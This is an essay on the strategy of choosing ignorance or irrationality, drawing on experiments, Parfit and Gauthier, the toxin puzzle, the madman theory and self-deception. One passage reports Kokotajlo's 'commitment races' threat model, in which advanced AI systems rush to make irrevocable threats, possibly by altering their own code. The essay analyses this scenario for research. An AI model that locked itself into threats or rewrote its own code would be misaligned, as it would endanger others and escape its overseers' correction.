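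Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested a choice closer to the one in Osborne's game. They showed pairs of participants two possible games and let each participant decide whether to learn, for free, which one they would play. Before play began, they told each player what the other had decided. The two games both involved common interests, both involved conflicting interests, or were one of each. Kandel and colleagues conclude that participants understood that giving up information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that their choices were consistent with rational behaviour.

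In an older auction experiment, Jamison and Karlan (2005), *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, found that bidders earned more when they had no information about how much the others valued the item. When bidders could choose between auctions with and without this information, half still preferred to have it. Jamison and Karlan suggest that some of them may have disliked bidding against unknown odds. This choice differs from Osborne's because it was about everyone's information, not just the bidder's own, but it suggests that many people want information even when it lowers their profits.

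### Ignorance as an excuse

Not looking can also help someone avoid blame. Conrads and Irlenbusch studied this with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer offered one of two options to a responder, who could accept it or leave both of them with nothing. The first option always paid the proposer more. In one state of the world, it gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while the second option split the money nearly equally. In the other state, the first option was better for both. The responder always knew the state.

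The experimenters varied how a proposer could end up not knowing it. The table shows the share of responders willing to accept the unfair offer.

| How the proposer came to know or not know | Proposer knew | Proposer didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenters decided | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Proposer decided | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Proposer decided, but attempts to look failed half the time | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

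Responders were more forgiving of ignorant proposers in all three cases, including when the ignorance was deliberate. But the samples are small, and none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. When ignorant proposers had been able to choose whether to look, responders accepted their offers most often if they couldn't tell whether the proposer had tried to. This fits the idea that doubt about intentions makes people more lenient.

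Ignorance helps the proposer in Cologne only because responders care whether she meant to treat them unfairly. A purely self-interested responder would accept €1 whatever the proposer knew. In Osborne's game, by contrast, player 1 is purely self-interested and predicts what an informed opponent will do.

Proposers who chose ignorance generally expected it to help. Of the 23 who chose it when the responder would find out, 19 thought a responder would accept the unfair offer from a proposer who hadn't looked, but only 10 thought so if the proposer had looked. One wrote that he wanted an excuse for making the offer. Conrads and Irlenbusch asked these questions after the proposers had decided, so some answers may be rationalisations.

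When responders would know whether the proposer had looked, 24% of proposers chose ignorance, compared with 12% when responders wouldn't know. This suggests that some people avoid the information to influence the responder, while others do it for their own peace of mind. But the condition in which responders wouldn't know had at most 32 proposers, so 12% is about four people, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

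Conrads and Irlenbusch adapted their design from a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang. In that experiment, one participant, the "dictator", chose between two options, and the recipient could not refuse the choice. Before choosing, the dictator could find out for free whether the option that paid him more would hurt the recipient. In experiments of this kind, about half of dictators don't find out, and they choose the more profitable option more often than those who do. Dana, Weber and Kuang called this "moral wiggle room", meaning that people who would feel bound to be fair if they knew the facts can be selfish if they don't.

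The recipient can't make concessions, so a dictator can't use ignorance to win one, but he may still want to look good to himself or to other people. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, a study in the *Economic Journal* with 6,421 participants, tested this by comparing the standard experiment with versions that removed any effect on a person's image and changed as little else as possible. Concern about image led people to avoid information, but the effect was much smaller than one might have expected. So a dictator who doesn't look may be protecting his conscience, or he may not care enough about the recipient to bother.

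The Copenhagen bargaining experiment is better evidence on strategic ignorance, because seeing the other player's demand raised no obvious moral question. A separate group, whose ignorance would have been hidden, chose not to know far less often, so most of those who chose visible ignorance were probably trying to change what the other player did.

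## Making oneself irrational to defeat a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that being unable to respond rationally can be an advantage in a conflict, as long as the other side knows about it. This goes further than refusing information, because a person who does that can still reason well with what she has. A threat works by attaching a penalty to refusing a demand. If the person threatened won't take the penalty into account, the threat can't change her decision, and an opponent who realises this has less reason to make it.

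### Commitment and the game of chicken

The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. The payoffs below are invented, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

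Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. Suppose the first driver throws her steering wheel out of the window while the second watches. He now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves, and she gets 1. Game theorists call this a commitment, because he can see that she has given up the ability to respond flexibly later.

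He doesn't need to be certain that her wheel is gone. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will go straight, his expected payoff is −0.1 whether he swerves or not, so he should swerve if he thinks the chance is any higher. But if he doesn't notice what she has done and goes straight, she can't avoid the crash.

A false belief could serve the same purpose as the missing wheel. If the first driver thought that a crash would cost her nothing, she would go straight whatever she expected him to do, and if he could tell, he would swerve. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, describe a similar case. The driver of a large car normally has the advantage, because a crash would do more damage to a small one. But if the driver of the small car is too drunk to weigh the risks, the other may have to give way. The disadvantage of such a belief is that it lasts beyond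 the contest. The first driver can replace her wheel afterwards, but if she still thinks that crashes are harmless, she will be in danger the next time she drives.

### The armed robbery

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turned Schelling's idea into a story called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a remote house and hears the owner calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

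The father sees that handing over the gold is unlikely to save them. He and his children could tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, so the robber has a reason to kill them all before he leaves. Refusing is dangerous too, because the robber may kill one child to show that he means what he says.

The father has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room, saying "I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. The robber can't do anything to make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since a man in this state probably won't write down the number of the robber's car. The robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

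Parfit's argument can be set out in six premises.

1. The robber will harm the family only if he expects this to get him the gold or help him escape.
2. While the father is sane, harming the family could do either, because the father might give in to threats and could later help the police.
3. Once the father is drugged, threats can't make him open the safe and he is a poor witness, and the robber can see this.
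4. The drug therefore takes away much of the robber's reason to harm the family.
5. The harm that the father may do while drugged is smaller than the harm that the drug is likely to prevent.
6. It is rational to do what one can reasonably expect to turn out best.

The father should therefore take the drug, even though it will make him act irrationally. Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether his acts under the drug might themselves count as rational, and the argument does not settle that question.

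Whether the father should take the drug depends on the risk to his family under each choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing the gold would be a loss of 30 to him and losing his family a loss of 1,000. If he complies, there is still a 20% chance that the robber will kill them, so his expected loss is 230 (30 + 0.2 × 1,000). If he takes the drug, its direct effects are a loss of 40 and the risk to his family falls to 5%, so his expected loss is 90 (40 + 0.05 × 1,000), and he should take it. If the risk after taking the drug were 19%, the two choices would be equally bad, and at any higher risk he should hand over the gold.

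The drug makes the father draw the wrong conclusion about what to do without giving him a false belief. He still knows that he loves his children and that the robber may kill them. A drug that made him forget the safe's combination might have protected the gold just as well, because no threat could then have made him reveal the combination, and he would have stayed sane enough to look after his children. But the robber would have had little reason to believe him, since any victim might claim to have forgotten, and the father would still have been a good witness.

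### What the case needs

The robber has to notice the change and understand it. A robber giving orders by telephone might hear only a man shouting, and one in the room might suspect an act, since any father would want to seem immune to threats. The real drug works better than pretence because a father who was only pretending would probably give himself away under torture. In a later version, Parfit removes the doubt by having the robber see the father take the drug and know what it does.

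Suppose the risk to the family is 5% if the robber understands that threats no longer work on the father, but 60% if he doesn't, because he will then carry out his threats to get the safe opened. With the costs above, the father should take the drug only if the robber is at least about 75% likely to understand. In the game of chicken, a 10% chance that the wheel was gone was enough. The thresholds differ because the second driver loses very little by swerving, whereas the robber loses the gold if he gives up too soon.

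For the father's irrationality to defeat the threat, the robber must also respond to incentives. Parfit's robber is cruel, but he harms people only to get something. If he were panicking, enjoyed killing, or had taken the same drug, he might shoot the children even though it gained him nothing.

The plan would also fail if the robber had already committed himself to the threat. He might have told an accomplice in the next room to shoot a child after five minutes unless the safe was open, and then broken off contact. Taking the drug would then only ensure that the safe stayed shut.

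The drug helps the father only if it causes the right kind of madness and wears off soon enough. A drug that made him mistake the robber for his brother might lead him to open the safe. Parfit's drug wears off quickly, and the father has no gun, so he is unlikely to seriously harm anyone before the police come. If the drug lasted a month, the danger he posed could easily push the total risk above 19%.

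### Threats, and people who ignore them

Parfit also considers lasting changes of character. He calls the statement "I shall do X unless you do Y" a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. A threat-ignorer never gives in to threats, even when refusing will be worse for her than giving in.

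Suppose two transparent business partners can earn 10 by working together and nothing by working apart. They would normally take 5 each. One of them becomes a threat-fulfiller and says that he won't work unless he gets 9. If the other cares only about her earnings, she will accept 1, because refusing would leave her with nothing. If she is a threat-ignorer and he can tell, he will expect a threat to leave them both with nothing, so he won't threaten her, and they will take 5 each.

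Parfit thought that if everyone were transparent, it would probably be best for each person to become a threat-ignorer who could also be trusted to keep promises. Such a person could make useful agreements without being open to blackmail. There would still be some risk, since a threat-fulfiller might make a threat by mistake and then carry it out, as happens in Parfit's story of two people and a bomb on a desert island.

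Ignoring threats wouldn't be enough to protect the father from the robber. If the father can't be frightened, the robber gains nothing by shooting a child to frighten him. But whatever the father does, killing witnesses may help the robber escape, so it is closer to a warning than a threat. The drug reduces both dangers because it makes the father unresponsive to threats and a poor witness.

### When both sides can commit

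A threat-ignorer is safe only if the person threatening her learns what she is like before he commits himself. In Parfit's island story, the man with the bomb "foolishly" failed to say in advance that he would disregard his victim's becoming a threat-ignorer. If he had said so and meant it, it would have been too late for her to become one. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead to disaster. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether their present options result from someone's past malice. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats unless it cares enough about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other. "First" depends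 on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time, so an agent that committed yesterday has no advantage over one that hasn't heard of the commitment.

Hurrying to commit leaves an agent less time to work out what to commit to. If both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo's main example is two advanced AI systems that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement, and they sometimes give different results.

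For example, suppose that two agents, A and B, have to divide 100 units of fuel and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50, and each agent values every unit it can use equally. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they will demand 117 units between them. Each will think that its own demand is fair and that the other is a bully.

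Kokotajlo argues that even if every agent clever enough to be dangerous saw this coming, each would still gain by committing a little sooner than the rest, although all would benefit if everyone took longer to think. He also argues that an AI system might bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, in response to the objection that people seldom fight ruinous battles over threats. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and who was lucky that she couldn't make the threat irrevocable. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and his argument applies only to agents that can make such commitments and show them to others.

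A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent should avoid predicting what the other agent will do until after making its own commitment. This is another use of strategic ignorance, since an agent can't be swayed by a commitment it doesn't know about. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. Two agents that both avoid predicting each other may still make incompatible demands, so ignorance alone can't prevent a clash.

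### The madman theory

Governments have tried to win concessions by appearing irrational. According to the "madman theory", a leader who seems mad can make an otherwise unbelievable threat, such as starting a nuclear war, more believable. Schelling and another nuclear strategist, Daniel Ellsberg, developed the idea in the early Cold War. *Four Types of Madness* (2019) reports a remark in which Richard Nixon named the theory and said he wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he "might do anything to stop the war".

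In 1969 Nixon raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge report that the Soviets eventually noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it was for. The Soviets may have thought it concerned their border conflict with China. Seitz and Talmadge use this case to show that erratic behaviour makes demands hard to understand. They also argue that leaders struggle to convince others that they are really mad. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hinted at nuclear war over Berlin, and Nixon, then vice-president, correctly judged that he was bluffing.

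Seitz and Talmadge apply the same points to Donald Trump's tariffs. Trump withdrew some of his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, which showed that he did care about costs. Canada had several American complaints to answer and little assurance that answering them would end the dispute. They accept that Trump won concessions from Britain, but attribute these largely to American economic strength. Individual cases can't settle whether seeming irrational helps, since nobody knows what a leader who seemed sane would have obtained.

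Latham's *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (2026) connects Trump's reversals on tariffs and military force with Nixon's madman theory. James Boys takes a more favourable view of the strategy's power, arguing in a book that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, but at enormous risk. The Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026) describes an event where he discussed the book.

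McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, was the first to test the theory on a large number of cases. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed to others. She then tested whether other countries were less likely to start a military dispute with a leader who seemed mad, and whether the target was less likely to respond with military action when such a leader started a dispute.

In a correction to the article, McManus (2020) fixed an error in her measure of relative military power and recalculated the results. The answer to the first question was no. Across 62,384 observations, each pairing two leaders in a given year, leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none, and the increase was much larger for leaders with a strong reputation. The finding held in nearly all of her checks, including one that compared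 only similar cases. She also controlled for how often each leader had recently started disputes, because news reports may call leaders mad when they are already in conflict.

The answer to the second question was less clear. Among 759 disputes, targets were more likely to respond militarily when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. But such leaders started only about 14 of the disputes, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders whose countries had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power. So the theory may work best for leaders of weaker countries who seem a little mad, a description that does not fit Nixon well.

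McManus suggests that a leader who seems mad can't credibly promise peace. A threat includes a promise to hold back if the other side complies. If a leader seems too mad to keep that promise, the threat could fail, because the other side may expect an attack even if it concedes.

| Leader making the threat | Chance of attack after refusal | Chance of attack after concession | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of conceding |
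| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seems sane | 10% | 0% | 10 | 20 |
| Seems slightly mad | 40% | 5% | 40 | 25 |
| Seems very mad | 90% | 80% | 90 | 100 |

The country should concede only to the leader who seems slightly mad, because a concession would do little to reduce the chance of attack by a leader who seems madder and might attack anyway. McManus's evidence for this explanation is mixed. In disputes that had already begun, a strong reputation for madness did more harm when the leader's country was relatively powerful, as one would expect if the target feared further attacks. For deterrence, the pattern was the opposite.

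A country can't move away from a neighbour whose leader seems mad, so it may decide to confront him before he grows stronger. The father in Parfit's example doesn't face this difficulty, because he wants the robber to go away, and the robber can make himself safe by leaving.

Experiments can separate the effect of seeming mad from that of other differences between leaders. In a research talk summarised in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the speaker draws on a survey and survey experiments to conclude that seeming mad makes a leader's threats more credible but his promises of peace less so, especially if he seems very mad. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found more support for madman theory than most earlier researchers had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also did him significant harm at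 home, which could weaken the strategy. People answering a survey don't have to live with the consequences of defying a nuclear power, so real governments may respond differently. These studies also measure only the effects of seeming mad, so they can't show that a leader would gain anything more by actually being mad.

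## Whether acting on a useful irrational disposition is rational

The father in Parfit's robbery story has good reason to take a drug that makes him act irrationally. His case raises the question of whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. The same problem arises for beliefs. If someone would be better off believing something, does that justify the belief?

Gauthier answered yes to the first question, because he wanted to show that keeping a promise can be rational even when the agent would gain by breaking it. On the standard self-interest theory, an act is rational if it can be expected to go best for the agent. Gauthier applied this test to dispositions instead, and counted an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that passes. Because other people can partly tell what someone is disposed to do, a person ready to break inconvenient promises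 would miss out on mutually beneficial agreements, so she would do better to be trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for her to keep her promises, including those she would gain by breaking. Parfit agrees that she may have reason to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes each act of keeping a promise rational.

### Three versions of Gauthier's view

Parfit tests the view by imagining two transparent people on a desert island. The man has a bomb and keeps threatening the woman, hoping to make her his slave. She turns herself into a threat-ignorer, reasonably expecting that he will see this and stop. But in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

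According to Gauthier's first version, which Parfit labels (A), it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed it would make our lives go better. The woman acquired hers for that reason, so (A) implies that it is rational for her to refuse the coconut, even though she knows that refusing will kill them both. Gauthier at first accepted this implication.

He later moved to (B), which requires that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. Once the man makes his fatal threat, the woman loses that reason, so (B) no longer implies that refusing is rational. But suppose she would have died years ago without the disposition, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Then acquiring it did make her life go better, even if it kills her today, and (B) again implies that she should refuse. Parfit grants that it makes some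 sense to stay true to a promise-keeping disposition that has served one well, but he sees no sense in dying for a habit of ignoring threats because it was once useful.

A defender of (B) could say that death is no worse than slavery. Parfit therefore adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the woman will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. Gauthier would have to agree that she should now try to lose her disposition. It is then hard to see how dying by acting on that disposition could be rational.

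Version (C) avoids all these results. Under (C), it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. The woman's disposition is now disastrous, so (C) doesn't imply that it is rational for her to refuse.

But (C) undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Suppose a woman gets a loan of £1,000 because the lender can see that she sincerely intends to repay it. Later she finds that she could keep the money without anyone knowing. Her trustworthiness benefited her when she asked for the loan, but now it only costs her £1,000, so (C) gives her no reason to repay. If she were negotiating another loan at the same moment, her trustworthiness might still benefit her. Parfit accepts that Gauthier's argument may work in such cases, but people can break some promises too quickly and secretly for this to matter.

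Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person couldn't bring herself to keep the money, so it can't be irrational for her to repay it. Parfit points out that the woman on the island might be equally unable to hand over the coconut. Her inability might excuse her from some criticism, but it wouldn't make her fatal refusal rational.

(C) also implies, oddly, that the drugged father acts rationally when he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His act counts as rational because it results from a state that is protecting him, even if the robber has already seen him take the drug and burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

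### Assurances and threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a different test. A person deciding whether to carry out a commitment should compare how her life will go if she keeps it with how it would have gone if she had never made it. If keeping it leaves her at least as well off, she should do the best thing consistent with the commitment. If not, she should do whatever is best for her now.

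He applies this to two situations involving a farmer and his neighbour. In the first, the farmer's crops ripen before the neighbour's, and the neighbour will help with the harvest only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. In the second, the neighbour plans to stop helping to maintain a lane they share, and the farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the neighbour stops. In both cases, only a sincere commitment will convince the neighbour. The table shows the farmer's payoffs. The harvest payoffs come from one of Gauthier's examples, and the lane payoffs are invented.

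| | Carries it out | Goes back on it | Never committed himself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance, after the neighbour has helped | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Threat, after the neighbour has stopped maintaining the lane | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When the time comes to act, the farmer would do better to go back on his word in both cases. Gauthier thinks he should still keep the assurance, because it has already worked and keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. He would have to carry out the threat only if it had failed, and doing so would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he shouldn't carry it out. Since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

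An assurance can pass the test without being a good bargain. If a buyer offers $100 for something worth that much to him, he should pay even if he later realises that the seller would have taken $50. Otherwise sellers couldn't rely on his offers. But if someone promises to meet a person for a trivial reason, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he would have done better to promise nothing, so the test allows him to break his word.

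However, the test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. If he could commit himself to helping regardless, he would expect 6.4, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so under the test he should break it. The neighbour can work this out, so he expects only 8 from helping (0.8 × 10). He gets 9 by not helping, so he doesn't help.

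Gauthier lets people judge a policy as a whole. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one rival's price cut and still gain from a policy of always retaliating. Gauthier considers retaliating rational in this case because the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. He makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would be so disastrous to carry out that no policy could make up for the loss.

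Judging whole policies brings back the problem with (B). If a policy of ignoring threats once saved the woman's life on the island, she may be better off having adopted it, even if she dies for it now, than if she had never adopted it. Gauthier allows people to change their minds when circumstances differ significantly from what they expected. This exception might cover the arrival of rescuers, but it helps less if she knew from the start that the man might have a lapse.

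MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that the test doesn't even justify returning the neighbour's help. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer can ask which intention would now be best. Intending to leave for Florida will get him 10, and intending to help will get him 8. He should therefore replace his original intention, by the same reasoning that led him to form it. The neighbour can foresee this and so won't help in the first place.

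MacIntosh thinks this problem will persist as long as the farmer's desires stay the same, so he proposes that the farmer change them. If the farmer came to value keeping his word at 3, helping would be worth 11 to him and leaving 10, so he would have no reason to reconsider. MacIntosh thinks such a change could make it rational to carry out threats as well as assurances.

This explains how a commitment could survive, but by the aims the farmer started with, he would still do better to leave. Parfit could say that the farmer had good reason to turn himself into someone who would later act against his original interests.

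### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier and Parfit both discuss people who manage to acquire a useful disposition. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where this seems impossible. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

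Most people would accept a day's illness for $1 million. You can't win the money by planning to take it and then change your mind, because then you don't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) sets out an argument that you can't win, which goes roughly as follows.

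1. By tomorrow afternoon, you will either have the money or not, whatever you then do.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will give you a reason not to.
3. You can see this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something if you believe you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
5. So you can't form the intention, and you can't win the money.

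Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because they depend on our reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on our evidence. A reward for intending to do something isn't a reason to do it. He allows that the rare person who never breaks a promise to themselves might still be able to form the intention.

Gauthier rejects the second step. Someone who forms the intention and drinks the toxin ends up with $1 million and a day's illness, which is better than never having formed the intention. So drinking passes his test, and a person who accepts the test can sincerely intend to drink. He adds that, if the billionaire allowed it, you would gladly spend an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth that would deliver the toxin in the morning. He argues that simply deciding to drink would surely be better, because it avoids the bad night.

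The couch example shows that being certain to drink the toxin would be worth a lot. But a person strapped to the couch doesn't choose to drink in the morning, so the example doesn't show that someone free to choose would have a reason to drink. Levy makes a related objection to the idea that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. The intention is rational because it earns $1 million, but drinking earns nothing. He argues that Gauthier fails to rule out rational irrationality, in which the best course of action includes an irrational act.

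Version (C) of Gauthier's view matches Kavka's here. After midnight, the disposition to drink brings no further benefit, so acting on it is no longer rational. If you accept (C), you can foresee this, so you will have trouble forming the intention to drink.

### Intending nuclear retaliation

Kavka had already raised a similar problem about nuclear deterrence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country faces a 20% chance of a nuclear attack that would cause a loss of 100. If its leader sincerely intended to retaliate, and the enemy could tell, the chance would fall to 1%, but the loss from an attack followed by retaliation would be 150. The intention reduces the expected loss from 20 to 1.5. Yet if the attack came, retaliating would add 50 to the country's losses without preventing any.

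Kroon (1996) explains in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that Kavka thought forming this intention could be morally and prudentially right, but that a rational and morally good leader couldn't form it. Kavka thought only a leader with some rational or moral blind spot could do so, and that the blind spot would be worth encouraging in these circumstances. Kroon disagrees, arguing that a fully rational leader can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational.

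A leader has one advantage over the person offered the toxin, who has to expect to drink it. Her intention is to retaliate if the enemy attacks, and she can be 99% confident that it won't. But if it did, she would have no good reason to retaliate, so step 4 of the argument still applies to her. If the enemy couldn't read her intentions, she could avoid the problem by bluffing.

In the 1980s Gauthier argued that retaliation itself is rational, because anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that a successful policy requires only the intention to retaliate, since deterrence works only if nobody has to retaliate. Any actual retaliation is an unwelcome side effect. This seems right, because a leader can accept the 1% risk that comes with the intention without thinking that retaliation would do any good. By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn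 his defence, because he thought a rational leader couldn't sincerely threaten something as apocalyptic as nuclear retaliation.

Kroon assumes that the deterrent threat works and carries little risk, which he admits is a huge and controversial assumption about the real world. The puzzle is about what follows if deterrence works, so it isn't evidence that deterrence does work.

### Whether usefulness can make a theory true

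Leaders and promise-makers might do better if they believed Gauthier's view, whether or not it is true. Someone who thinks that retaliation would be rational can decide to threaten it without drugs or hypnosis. Gauthier originally used this kind of benefit to argue for his view. He started from the standard self-interest theory and claimed that people would be better off if they believed his view instead. He inferred that, by that theory's own standard, they should switch, and concluded that his view is true.

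The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a dilemma for this argument in a letter to Parfit. The two theories conflict over whether acts such as drinking the toxin are rational, so they can't both be true. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's view is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Either way, the argument doesn't support Gauthier's view.

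One possible reply is that the self-interest theory is right about which beliefs to adopt and wrong only about which acts are rational. The two theories would then no longer conflict over the first step. But that step would still show only that Gauthier's view is worth believing, which would be equally true if the view were a useful illusion.

Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the self-interest theory. In *Assure and Threaten*, he argues that beliefs aim at truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but that actions have no comparable standard. On his view, an action is therefore rational if it comes from a way of deliberating that serves the agent's aims. His main disagreement with Parfit is that Parfit judges each act separately. Even if Gauthier is right about actions, his view of what makes them rational is itself a belief, so by his own account it aims at truth. The benefits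 of believing it can't show that it is true.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to cause belief

Parfit objects that arguments like Gauthier's rest on confusing a reason to believe something with a reason to cause oneself to believe it. The demon's reward for a belief about pink bow ties gives people a good reason to visit a hypnotist who could instill the belief, but no reason to think it true.

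Philosophers often explain this by distinguishing object-given reasons, which concern what a belief is about, from state-given reasons, which concern the effects or other features of having the belief. On the usual account, only object-given reasons are the right kind of reason for a belief. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* argues that this account can't explain some good reasons against believing or intending something. For example, a detective who will get laboratory results tomorrow has a good reason not to make up her mind today, even though the fact that results are coming isn't evidence of who committed the crime. So the right kind of reason may not always be object-given, but the demon's reward still seems to be the wrong kind.

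Some philosophers, known as pragmatists, reject the distinction. Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, defends a principle she calls Equal Treatment, that beliefs are rational in the same way as anything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational just when it maximises expected value, then so is believing something. She rejects both the view that evidence alone makes a belief rational and the compromise that a belief can be rational in one sense and irrational in another, with no way to weigh the two.

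Her view has the advantage of giving a single answer to a question people really ask. Rinard (2019) mentions people who agonise over whether to believe in God or to trust that an accused friend is innocent. Suppose the evidence about the friend is evenly balanced, but doubting him would end the friendship. On the compromise view, the evidence doesn't support believing him, but believing him is worth doing, which leaves the person no clearer about what to believe.

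Pragmatists can also answer the objection that nobody can form a belief just because it would be beneficial. Nobody can write a book without doing many other things first, but people still write books for pleasure. Similarly, a person might believe something for its benefits even if she had to take indirect steps to form the belief. Some of Rinard's opponents might reply that practical reasons apply only to those steps, not to the belief itself. On this view, warmth is a reason to put on wool socks but not to wear them. Rinard argues that their case against pragmatism would still fail.

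Parfit and Rinard could agree that anyone offered the demon's reward should visit the hypnotist, but they would disagree about whether the resulting belief was rational. Pragmatism also faces a practical difficulty. Suppose a man's evidence gives his friend's restaurant a 20% chance of success, but he would be happier with a credence of 90%. He could invest £10,000, which would become £20,000 if the restaurant succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a credence of 90% he would invest, expecting to gain £8,000, although on his evidence the expected result is a loss of £6,000. To decide whether the happiness is worth that risk, he has to use the 20%. If he used the 90%, the belief would seem both pleasant and profitable. So even if usefulness makes a belief rational, he needs credences that follow the evidence to find out which beliefs are useful.

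## Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. He thought natural selection had given people this useful tendency. Someone who believes a falsehood can repeat it with a clear conscience, without the hesitation or fidgeting that may give away a person who knows he is lying.

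Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed this idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that self-deception helps a deceiver by hiding the signs of lying, saving mental effort and reducing the punishment if others discover the deception. These benefits depend on different facts, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

### What a deceiver gains by believing the story

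If a man selling a car with a faulty gearbox has convinced himself that the gearbox is sound, buyers can't catch him lying, because he isn't lying. This helps him only if they would otherwise have noticed signs that he was lying.

A seller who believes his own story saves effort, which would help him even if buyers could never spot a lie. Unlike a liar, he doesn't have to keep the truth in mind and make sure that none of his answers reveals it, so he can give his full attention to the price.

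The lighter punishment matters only after the gearbox fails. A buyer who thinks the seller made an honest mistake may just want his money back, while one who thinks the seller lied may also want revenge. The seller can get this benefit even if he was no more convincing than a liar would have been, but he loses it if the buyer realises that the seller avoided finding out about the gearbox.

Von Hippel and Trivers also argue that people who overrate themselves gain socially because they show more confidence than they have reason to feel. This could work on a listener who isn't looking for lies, such as an interviewer who likes confident applicants.

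### How one mind can deceive itself

When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and acts on purpose. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, describes two puzzles that arise if self-deception works the same way. The seller would have to believe both that the gearbox is faulty and that it is sound, which seems impossible. He would also have to carry out a plan to fool himself while knowing the plan, and it is hard to see how that could work.

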